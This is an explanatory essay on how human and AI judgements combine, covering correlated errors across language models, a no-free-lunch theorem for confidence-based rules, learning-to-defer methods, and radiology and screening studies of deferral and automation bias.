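Metaculus runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

The tie doesn't show whether the two teams made the same errors, because two equally accurate judges may fail on exactly the same cases or never fail together. For forecasts scored by squared error, there is an exact expression for what a tied pair gains by averaging:

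gain = ¼ × the average squared difference between their forecasts.

If the professionals and bots typically differed by 20 percentage points, a plain average would lower the squared error by 0.01. A typical difference of 4 points would lower it by only 0.0004. Wilson notes that the gap between the teams was small compared with the variation from question to question, which suggests that each team did better on some questions. Someone would have to compare their forecasts question by question to find out what the teams could gain by working together.

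### A second AI instead of a human

A second AI would be a cheaper and faster partner for an AI than a person, but its errors might be too similar. In the image experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, errors were much more alike between two networks than between a person and a network. Newer measurements suggest that language models also tend to make the same errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 current models and found an average φ between pairs of 0.46 on an easy mix of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that models got 282 of 4,264 questions wrong together, when independent errors would have produced about 45. For two models, those figures imply a φ of about 0.6.

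The human-AI values given earlier were lower, at 0.28 in Xu and colleagues' data and about 0.3 for physicians and the strongest model in the diagnosis study. These values come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Zöller and colleagues compared both kinds of partner on the same cases and found that groups mixing physicians and models beat groups of models alone.

Choosing a second AI from another company doesn't help much. In Chen's data, models from the same company had an average φ of 0.53 on the easy mix, compared with 0.46 for models from different companies, and on the harder set the difference was only 0.02. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false claim. They used probes, simple classifiers that infer from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With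 one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. If the second model's errors are less correlated with the first's but it also makes more of them, the two can be wrong together just as often.

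Adding more models does not correct the errors that all of them make. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 were wrong on 17 problems. A statistical model that used the correlations between every pair of models predicted about 8 such problems. No rule that picks one of the models' answers could have solved those 17. A person might have solved some of them, but Chen collected no human answers. The answer key may also have been wrong for some of them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six science questions out of 46 that four models from two companies all got wrong, and it lists flawed questions among the possible causes.

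When two models are both wrong, they also tend to give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate of 87%. A majority vote of its 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. (Part of that loss comes from weaker models outvoting the best one.)

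More accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for shared developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure of their own,

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, whether right or wrong. Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if they erred independently. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

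Both studies drew on the same public leaderboard, so they are less independent than they seem. Flawed questions could also produce part of the trend, because as models improve, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of their remaining "errors", and good models will agree on those.

A human is still not always the better partner, because accuracy also matters. The table compares three partners for an AI that is right 80% of the time, using values of φ close to those measured.

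| Partner | φ with the AI | Only the partner right | Only the AI right | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, right 80% of the time | 0.3 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 1 |
| Second AI, right 80% of the time | 0.5 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 1 |
| Human, right 70% of the time | 0.3 | 8.5% | 18.5% | 2.2 |

An equally accurate human is a better partner for an AI than a second AI or a less accurate human. But a human who is ten points less accurate corrects barely more of the AI's errors than a second AI could, and the team needs a much better signal to know when to believe her. As AI models become more accurate than people, a second AI can become the better partner, even though its errors are more like the first one's.

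### Whether the difference will last

The trend among language models doesn't show whether their errors will become more like people's. Models could become more like one another but less like people, for instance if developers train them more on checkable answers and less on human text. They could also become more like both one another and people. Goel and colleagues mention early evidence that image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more similar to people's.

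To settle whether human and AI errors will go on differing, researchers would need to have people and successive models answer the same questions, and publish the results for each question. Goel and colleagues ask developers to release models' answers to individual questions alongside their scores. Human answers are scarcer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a statistical extrapolation to compare current models with forecasts that superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) made in 2024. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, which could provide forecasts by people and current models on the same questions.

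Tracking φ, the correlation between human and AI errors, over time could be misleading, because its highest possible value falls as the two judges' accuracies move apart. If the human is right 70% of the time and the AI 98%, φ can't exceed 0.22, and it reaches that value when the human fails on every case that the AI gets wrong. An observer who saw φ fall from 0.3 to 0.22 as the AI improved might think the errors had become more different, even though the human could no longer correct any of the AI's errors.

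A more useful measure is how often the human is right when the AI is wrong. In Xu and colleagues' data it was 29%, compared with a human accuracy of 50% on all the questions. People will still have something to add if this rate holds steady from one model to the next, although there will be fewer errors to correct, but not if it falls towards zero. It might fall simply because better models get only the hardest questions wrong, so researchers should also check how often, on those questions, a second person is right when the first is wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for pairs of models. It compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with how often other models do so on the same question, which helps to distinguish a weakness shared by the pair from a question with one tempting wrong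 answer.

The questions also have to be new to the models. Spiro flagged 27% of the forecasting questions because the models had probably seen their outcomes in training. And the people have to answer without AI help, which gets harder to ensure as more of them use AI daily.

Gorbett and colleagues can find a minimum rate of shared error even when nobody knows the right answers. They present each claim together with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A judge who accepts both must be wrong about one, so two judges who each accept both share an error. Counting these cases gives the minimum. But the count misses every case in which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, and judges trained to be consistent make mostly errors of that kind.

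## Whether confidence shows which member is right

When a human and an AI disagree, their team could follow the more confident one. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that this can leave the team less accurate than either member, even if both know exactly how reliable they are. It proves the same of almost every other fixed rule.

### A rule that fails with two calibrated judges

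The theorem is about yes-or-no questions scored by accuracy. Each member gives a perfectly calibrated probability that the answer is Yes. A member working alone answers Yes when its probability is above 50%. The team's rule uses only the two probabilities to choose Yes or No, and it always gives the same answer for the same pair.

Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate member, whatever cases the team faces. This requirement is much weaker than complementarity, but they prove that only rules that essentially always follow the same member meet it. Any rule that makes real use of both members will do worse than both on some sets of cases.

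The following 82 cases are one such set for a team that follows the more confident member.

| Cases | Right answer | AI's probability of Yes | Human's probability of Yes | Who is right | More confident member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 90% | 20% | Only the human | Wrong |
| 36 | Yes | 90% | 100% | Both | Right |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 20% | Only the AI | Right |
| 4 | No | 20% | 90% | Only the AI | Wrong |
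| 36 | Yes | 100% | 90% | Both | Right |
| 1 | Yes | 20% | 100% | Only the human | Right |

Both members are calibrated. The AI gives Yes a probability of 90% on 40 cases, of which 36 are Yes; 20% on five, of which one is Yes; and 100% on the other 37, all of which are Yes. The human's figures are the same. Each member is wrong on five cases, so each is 93.9% accurate, and they are never wrong together, so the oracle ceiling is 100%. But the team is wrong on eight cases, which makes it 90.2% accurate. Averaging the two probabilities would produce the same eight errors, because the average of 90% and 20% is 55%, so the answer would still be Yes.

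The rule also fails because confidence is a poor guide to who is right when the two members disagree, which is the only time the rule matters. Over all 82 cases, each member's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77 (counting ties as half). Among the ten cases of disagreement, the AUROC is 0.28, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

The table follows the construction in the proof. Any rule that doesn't always follow the human must contradict her at some pair of probabilities. In this example, the AI gives Yes a probability of 90%, the human gives it 20%, and the rule answers Yes. The construction starts with cases that get this pair of probabilities and makes the rule's answer wrong on all of them. These are the four cases in the first row. It then adds 36 Yes cases that the AI can't tell apart from those four, which makes the AI calibrated.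 The human is certain about these 36. Finally, it adds one Yes case that the human can't tell apart from the four, which makes her calibrated. The AI is certain about this one.

The rule and the AI, which agreed on the first group, are now both wrong on all of it. The human is right on that group and wrong only on her one added case, so the rule ties with the AI and loses to her. If the rule doesn't always follow the AI either, the same steps produce a second set of cases, on which the rule loses to the AI and does no better than the human. Mixing the two sets gives a set on which the rule loses to both.

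Changing the rule doesn't help. A rule that answered No when the members said 90% and 20% would get all 82 of these cases right, but the same construction yields another set of 92 cases on which that rule makes 18 errors and each member makes 10. Calibration determines how often a judge is right when it says 90%, but not how often it is right when it says 90% and the other judge disagrees.

### Certainty, independence and knowledge of the case

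Peng and colleagues allow one exception. A team can follow the same member by default and switch to the other whenever the other is certain, since a calibrated judge who is certain is never wrong. They compare this to officials sometimes leaving line calls in tennis and offside calls in football to a machine. The second member only corrects the first one's obvious errors, like someone who overrules Meehl's formula only when she knows about the broken leg.

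When the two members disagree, being nearly certain doesn't show that a member is right, even if that member is well calibrated. Suppose a doctor says she is 99% sure on each of 100 cases and is right on 99 of them. If the AI agrees with her on those 99 and disagrees on the other one, she is perfectly calibrated but wrong in the only case where she overrules it. Few judges outside mathematics are entitled to complete certainty, so the exception for complete certainty is more useful as a way to divide up work than as a guarantee.

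The theorem also needs its other assumptions. A team that tossed a coin to decide whom to follow would score the average of its members' accuracies, so it would never do worse than the worse member or better than the better one. Peng and colleagues point out that if the team gives a probability, scored by squared error, then averaging the members' probabilities also never does worse than the worse member.

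Independence matters more. If Yes and No are equally common, and the two members' evidence is independent given the right answer, then following the more confident member is the best rule, because the stronger evidence always outweighs the weaker. The evidence in the table is far from independent, because whenever the answer is Yes, at least one member is certain of it. So if neither is certain of Yes, the answer must be No.

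The theorem does not apply to a person who can see the case. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make this point with a model in which the final decision can depend on the situation as well as on the two answers. A doctor can accept an AI's 90% for one patient and reject it for the next because of something in the notes. They say the theorem shows that complementarity is generally impossible for fixed rules, but this overstates the result. The theorem rules out only a fixed rule that works on every set of cases, so a fixed rule may still work well on a given set. Their evidence is mixed. In seven clinical case studies they found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI made people less likely to correct it.

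A team can also escape the theorem by collecting data. Anyone with records of both members' judgments on each of the 82 cases would soon notice that the correct answer was No whenever the two disagreed and neither was certain. A rule fitted to those records would make no errors.

### Learning when to defer

Researchers in machine learning call this approach "learning to defer". The idea of a classifier that declines to answer goes back at least to 1957, and in 2018 Madras, Pitassi and Zemel added a model of what the human would do with the cases it declined. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. Let r be 1 if the rule sends a case to the human and 0 if it keeps the AI's answer. Training looks for the AI and the rule that together minimise the average, over all cases, of

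(1 − r) × (1 if the AI is wrong) + r × (1 if the human is wrong).

The best rule sends a case to the human when, given the case's features, she is at least as likely to be right as the AI's most probable answer. It therefore compares the two members on each kind of case, whereas the theorem's rules use only two probabilities.

Developers can't minimise a count of errors directly, because neural networks learn by small adjustments and the count moves in jumps. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found a smooth substitute, and minimising it leads to the same best rule as minimising the count. The network gets an extra output, "defer", alongside the possible answers. The substitute rewards a high score for the right answer on every training case, and also for "defer" on cases that the human got right. Each training case therefore needs its features, the right answer and the human's own answer. Collecting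 the human answers is expensive, because people have to judge thousands of cases that the AI could have handled.

Suppose the 80/70 pair reads scans, a fifth of which come from an old machine. The AI is right on 85% of the new machine's scans and 60% of the old one's, and the human is right on 70% of both. A learned rule that sends the human only the old machine's scans and leaves the rest to the AI raises the team's accuracy to 82%.

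The example also shows why such rules fail when the human changes. The rule relies on a past measurement of her accuracy on the old machine's scans, which was 70%. If that accuracy drops to 60%, the team does no better than the AI alone. If it drops to 55%, the team scores 79% and would do better without her, but the rule will still send her those scans.

### Deferral in medical screening

The best-known medical test of such a rule is a study by Google researchers and others, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. In the preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues assume that a hospital has bought a diagnostic AI it isn't allowed to alter. They therefore add a small second model, CoDoC, which uses only the AI's confidence score for a scan to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or pass the scan to clinicians. To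 fit CoDoC, they needed the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past case. CoDoC uses these records to estimate who is more likely to be right at each score, and smooths the estimates so that a few cancer cases can't distort them.

They tested it on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two people usually read each scan there, with a third opinion if needed.

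| | Cancers caught | False alarms among healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 6.1% |
| Two readers | 67.6% | 3.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers | 68.3% | 3.1% |

The combination beat both on both measures, although its lead over the readers in cancers caught was too small to be statistically clear. It also cut the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. (By these figures false alarms fell by about a fifth, though the abstract says 25%.)

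The second test used chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh and five commercial AI systems, all more accurate than the radiologists. For three of the systems, passing some X-rays to a radiologist reduced false alarms without missing significantly more true cases. With one of these, the share of people without tuberculosis whom the team correctly cleared rose from 62.7% to 67.7%. The radiologists improved on the results of more accurate AI systems, which is evidence against the view that the better member should always decide alone.

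CoDoC brought no gain for the two most accurate systems. To check whether a better rule might have, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC defer to the radiologists in up to ten separate bands of scores, and fitted it to the same cases they tested it on. Even with these advantages, it hardly improved on the AI. No rule based on those systems' confidence alone could have made the radiologists useful, but one that also used the radiologists' confidence, or the X-ray itself, might have.

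Both tests were retrospective. The clinicians had already read every scan, and a program worked out afterwards which of their decisions would have counted. Since then, a randomised trial called MASAI has tested AI triage in breast screening. According to *TRUST* (2026), a paper on the same problem, the triage reduced radiologists' screen-reading by 44% while maintaining the cancer detection rate. But the trial compared AI-supported screening with standard double reading, not with an AI working alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

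### When the human changes

In the English data, CoDoC also improved the results of every reader whose decisions had not been used to fit it. This suggests that it can handle differences between people, but a single person's accuracy also varies. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Even in a simple picture-labelling task, they found nine people who passed the attention checks but became at least ten points less accurate in the second half of a session.

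Their remedy is to make the deferral rule depend on time. One version learns a separate rule for each position in the sequence of cases. Another uses a network with memory that also receives the human's most recent result. They tested both on photographs, with simulated humans whose accuracy rose and fell the way three real people's had.

| Person imitated | Rule that ignores time | Separate rule for each position | Network with memory |
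|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Second | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Third | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

Both versions also beat the AI alone and the human alone. However, the simulated humans' errors depended only on the time, not on the picture, so they were unrelated to the AI's errors. This makes any form of deferral look better than it is. When Mou and colleagues replayed the three people's real answers, the network's gains over the rule that ignores time were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. But there were only 200 answers per person, and the last gain could be chance.

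Most of the improvement came from learning the usual daily pattern. Without any feedback on the human's results, the network's score fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback matters more when someone departs from her usual pattern, but the system gets it only for cases it sends her. If the system stops sending cases to a tired doctor, it won't detect that she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) goes further and has the rule keep learning during use, as the available experts and their reliability change.

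A deferral rule can also cause the change itself, by altering the mix of cases that people see. AI systems tend to be least sure about whatever was rare in their training data. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three standard deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods could pass about a tenth of all cases to people, they passed on 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) also found that malignant cases were over-represented among those its two networks would have deferred.

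Pesenti and colleagues tested how an uneven mix of cases affects people by asking 226 volunteers to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Smooth galaxies made up half the pictures for one group, nine in ten for another, and one in ten for a third. The group with the even mix was right 75% of the time, and the other two were right 65% and 66% of the time. People did worse on whichever kind was more common. They recognised 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when they made up half the pictures, and 62% when they made up nine in ten.

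This is the opposite of the better-known problem in airport security, where screeners miss weapons because weapons are rare. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a fairly even mix, grew uneasy after a run of identical answers and switched when they shouldn't have. Their follow-up analysis supports this but was exploratory. The participants got no feedback or warning about the mix, so a warning might help. If it didn't, a loss of ten points would cancel everything the team gained by deferring in the example of the old scanner.

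### When a less accurate AI is the better partner

The tuberculosis results show that an AI can be accurate even though its confidence is a poor guide to when to ask for help. An organisation choosing an AI to work with people might therefore do better with a less accurate one whose confidence is a better guide. Li and Steyvers work out when the less accurate AI is the better choice.

In their model, the AI is right with probability θ. Its confidence, on a log-odds scale, follows one bell curve when it is right and another, with a lower average and the same spread, when it is wrong. Discrimination is the distance d between the two averages, measured in units of the spread, and the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve. In the simplest version the human is right with the same probability c on every case. The team works out how likely the AI is to be right,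 given its confidence, and goes with the human whenever that figure is below c. Then

team accuracy = c × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)],

where r = [logit(c) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2, and logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The first square bracket is the share of cases that go to the human. The last term is the share that the AI keeps and gets right.

For a human who is right 70% of the time, the formula gives these team accuracies.

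| AI's AUROC | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (confidence is useless) | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 76.0% |
| 0.7 | 81.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.85 | 85.7% | 83.4% |

When the human is reasonably accurate, an AI that is right 75% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.85 makes a better partner than one that is right 80% of the time with an AUROC of 0.6. The pair's accuracy is about three percentage points higher. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion. If the human is right only half the time, the more accurate AI is the better partner, with a joint accuracy of 80.0% versus 78.6%, because knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong is of little use if the human can't do much better in those cases.

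The formula also assumes that the human is just as likely to be right on the AI's errors as on any other case. If φ is instead 0.3, close to the values measured for people and AI, nearly all of the advantage disappears, even if the team adjusts its threshold accordingly. The 83.4% falls to about 80.2%, and the 80.2% falls to about 80.0%.

Li and Steyvers tested the model on the distorted photographs that Steyvers and colleagues had used earlier. They paired each person with each of 20 versions of the image-recognition networks and used a statistical rule to follow whichever member had been right more often at their reported level of confidence. Across pairs, predicted and actual team accuracy correlated at 0.92. After adjusting for both members' accuracy, teams did better when the AI discriminated better, and better human discrimination had an effect of similar size. Some people also made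 better partners than others who were more accurate.

The effect of the AI's discrimination was about half as strong in the data as in the model, at 0.07 against 0.15 in the same regression. Correlated errors may partly explain this, because people and networks found many of the same photographs hard. The rule may also have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers estimated each confidence level's track record from the same 200 images on which they scored the pair. No person in the study saw an AI's answer, so the results don't show whether people can use an AI's better discrimination themselves.

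### How well people know when they are right

A deferral rule usually decides whether to consult the human before she has looked at the case. This saves effort, but the decision can't draw on what only she knows. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that a rule must be able to identify the cases on which each member is better, and that it can't do this if the human relies on information the system can't observe.

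Suppose an AI is right about 80% of a group of patients whose records look alike. Half of the patients have told their doctor something important, and she is right about 95% of those and 55% of the rest. The system has only her average accuracy, 75%, so it never refers any patients to her and the team scores 80%. If it could tell the two halves apart, the team would score 87.5%. The doctor probably can tell, so asking how confident she is might recover the difference, but she would have to look at every patient.

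Whether a person's confidence is worth asking for seems to depend on the task. People labelling distorted photographs can see when a picture is too blurred to make out, and using their confidence ratings slightly improved the combined accuracy. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) used a task that gives people fewer clues about their own errors. Participants were given five facts about someone, such as age and occupation, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In a small preliminary study, their confidence had no statistical relationship with their accuracy.

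Ma and colleagues therefore estimated each person's chance of being right without asking for it. A participant first answered 20 cases alone. A program fitted simple if-then rules to the answers, and the participant corrected any rules that didn't match their thinking. For each new case, the program found the ten most similar cases with known answers, used the rules to predict the participant's answer to each, and calculated how often those predicted answers were right, giving closer matches more weight. In a trial with 30 people, this method identified the right member in 76% of the cases that only one of the two got right. The usual method, which uses the AI's answer whenever its confidence is above 70%, did so in 67%.

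The main experiment had 289 valid participants, who each judged 20 further cases in one of five ways. The AI was right on 14 of the 20.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI (human alone) | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| AI's answer, with both members' estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| AI's answer at once if the AI was likelier to be right, otherwise only after their own | 76.7% |
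| AI's answer only if the AI was likelier to be right, with an explanation in every case | 75.4% |

The AI alone scored 70%, which was lower than the human alone. Teams using the three new designs scored between 3.3 and 4.6 points higher than the human alone. Showing only the AI's confidence did not help, because it made people agree more with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong.

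These gains amount to less than one extra right answer in 20. Only the second of the three designs was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027, against 0.078 for the other two). Every participant judged the same 20 cases, which the researchers had picked so that the AI would be about as accurate as people and its confidence would be well calibrated. With a stronger AI, it would have been harder for the human and AI together to do better than either alone.

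People didn't always use the estimates. Of the 59 who saw both members' chances of being right, 19 said they followed whichever was higher and 15 said they ignored the figures. Some doubted that a program could accurately estimate their ability. The most successful design showed no figures and varied only the point at which people saw the AI's answer. Several participants said that committing to an answer first made them think harder and stick to their own view, while one admitted that they more or less gave in to the AI whenever its answer came first.

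## Whether seeing the AI's answer makes people repeat its errors

A person who sees an AI's answers can become more accurate overall but much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Both changes come from adopting the AI's answer when the two disagree. In the first section's example of assistance, the 80/70 pair err independently, and the human switches to the AI's answer in 70% of the cases where only the AI is right and in half of the cases where only she is right.

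| Out of 100 cases | Human right, working alone | Human right, after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 56 | 72.8 |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 14 | 7 |
| All cases | 70 | 79.8 |

Her overall accuracy rises by almost ten points. But on the cases the AI gets wrong, it falls from 70% to 35%, and the error correlation φ between her answers and the AI's rises from 0 to about 0.56. She can now correct only half as many of the AI's errors as before, though the bottom row alone would look like a success.

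If people can't help repeating the AI's errors once they see its answer, a team should keep the two judgements separate and use a rule to choose between them. A better interface might be enough if people repeat the errors only because of how the answer is presented.

### Explanations and wrong answers

Many researchers hoped that an AI's explanations would help people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the earlier experiments that seemed to show that explanations helped, the AI alone was more accurate than the human-AI team. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

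The researchers therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of people working alone. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 Amazon book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. The researchers chose items on which their AI, a small language model by today's standards, scored 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT. Workers learned after each answer whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

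Every group that saw the AI's answers did better than both people alone and the AI alone. On the beer reviews in the main study, people alone scored 82%, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. No explanation, even one written by a person, did significantly better than showing confidence alone.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, people caught more of the AI's errors when they saw an explanation. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those errors were obvious, so people learned to be wary.

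The LSAT result may be the most relevant to current chatbots. No program of the time could write a reasonable explanation for these questions, so one of the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones. Today's language models produce such arguments for almost any question. If people react to them as these workers did, they will find wrong answers harder to reject when the reasoning is fluent.

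The workers' success is also less impressive than it looks. When two members are equally accurate, the break-even ratio is about 1, so almost any sign of whom to believe is good enough. On the beer reviews, the AI got 24 of its 25 most confident answers right and 18 of the other 25. Suppose a rule had kept the AI's confident answers and given the other 25 reviews to people who saw no advice. If those people had scored their usual 82%, the team would have got 44.5 of the 50 right. That is 89%, the same as the people who saw everything. (The reviews that confused the AI may have been harder for people too, which would lower this figure.)

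### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Online workers have little expertise to lose, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) tested 227 professional radiologists on the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. Amin and colleagues cite this experiment as a case of advice making diagnoses worse.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray. In some cases they also saw the AI's predictions, in some the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and in some both. The AI, a 2019 image classifier called CheXpert, had only the X-ray. The AI and the radiologists each gave a probability for each possible finding. Some radiologists read the same patients with and without the AI, either at least two weeks apart or always without the AI first. Most of the findings have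 no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained information missing from the AI's.

They did not use this advantage. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' verdict. They also took slightly longer. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced their error by about 4%.

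The average combines gains and losses in accuracy. The AI's prediction made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but less accurate when the AI was unsure or when the radiologists had already been confident that a finding was absent.

Simple copying doesn't explain this, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that they gave the AI's evidence about 0.26 of the proper weight, close to the 0.285 that Kong and colleagues estimated for people using chatbots. But this can't be the whole explanation either, because someone whose only mistake is giving good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, so seeing the evidence can't leave them worse off.

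The radiologists must sometimes have moved in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding and the AI estimates the probability at 30%. Taken alone, this looks like evidence for the finding. But suppose the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI usually estimates 60% for X-rays with a shadow like that. Then 30% is evidence against the finding, and she should lower her estimate. If she treats the AI's figure as independent of what she has seen, she will raise her estimate instead.

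To test this explanation, the researchers used the radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. They worked out what each prediction would mean to a radiologist who allowed for the overlap and to one who ignored it.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error after seeing the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reader moves in the right direction, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
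| Reader moves in the right direction, but may go too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Reader moves in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

For comparison, the average error was about 0.22. The three changes almost exactly cancel when weighted by how common they are, which fits the lack of any average benefit. A statistical model in which radiologists ignored the overlap also fitted their estimates much better than two models in which they allowed for it. Only that model reproduced how radiologists raised their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%.

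The evidence is indirect, because it comes from the radiologists' estimates and not their own accounts of their reasoning, and the researchers hadn't preregistered this part of the analysis. Still, it is stronger in one respect than the laboratory evidence on correlation neglect, because the radiologists were experts doing something close to their normal work and had been told that the AI used only the X-ray.

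In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data using 15 findings and counting right and wrong answers. The radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Those who were less accurate alone gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy, also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in calibration. This second result is fragile, since it was no longer statistically clear when Martin measured calibration in another common way.

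Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should read each X-ray, given the cost of a radiologist's time and the harm from a missed finding. Under the best policy, radiologists almost never read an X-ray with the AI's help. The AI decided the cases where it was confident, because it did better on them alone than radiologists did with its help. If a missed finding was harmful enough, radiologists read about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If they had been ideal reasoners, the best policy would have shown them the prediction far more often.

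It is harder to tell what happens after years of use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have been checking less carefully as the number of scans each read per month nearly doubled. Patient deaths didn't change, which is evidence against a large harm, but death rates are too crude a measure to settle the question. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, and others hardly any.

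### Asking for the person's own judgement first

One way to protect a person's judgement is to have her answer before she sees the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar measures. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time.

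Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient, and it combines these three measures because they did about equally well. The middle column is the difference between the other two.

| | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
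|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | about 40% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | about 72% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation after an extra step | 57% | about 67% | 27% |

When people saw the AI's suggestion at once, they lost almost all their ability to answer correctly where the AI was wrong. The extra step restored part of that ability, and the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion fell from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also seem to have rejected more of the correct suggestions. Both groups scored far below the 75% they could have reached by always copying the AI.

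People also found the designs with the extra step more complex, and they tended to like and trust a design less the more it helped them when the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who said they enjoyed hard thinking showed a clear benefit when the AI was wrong.

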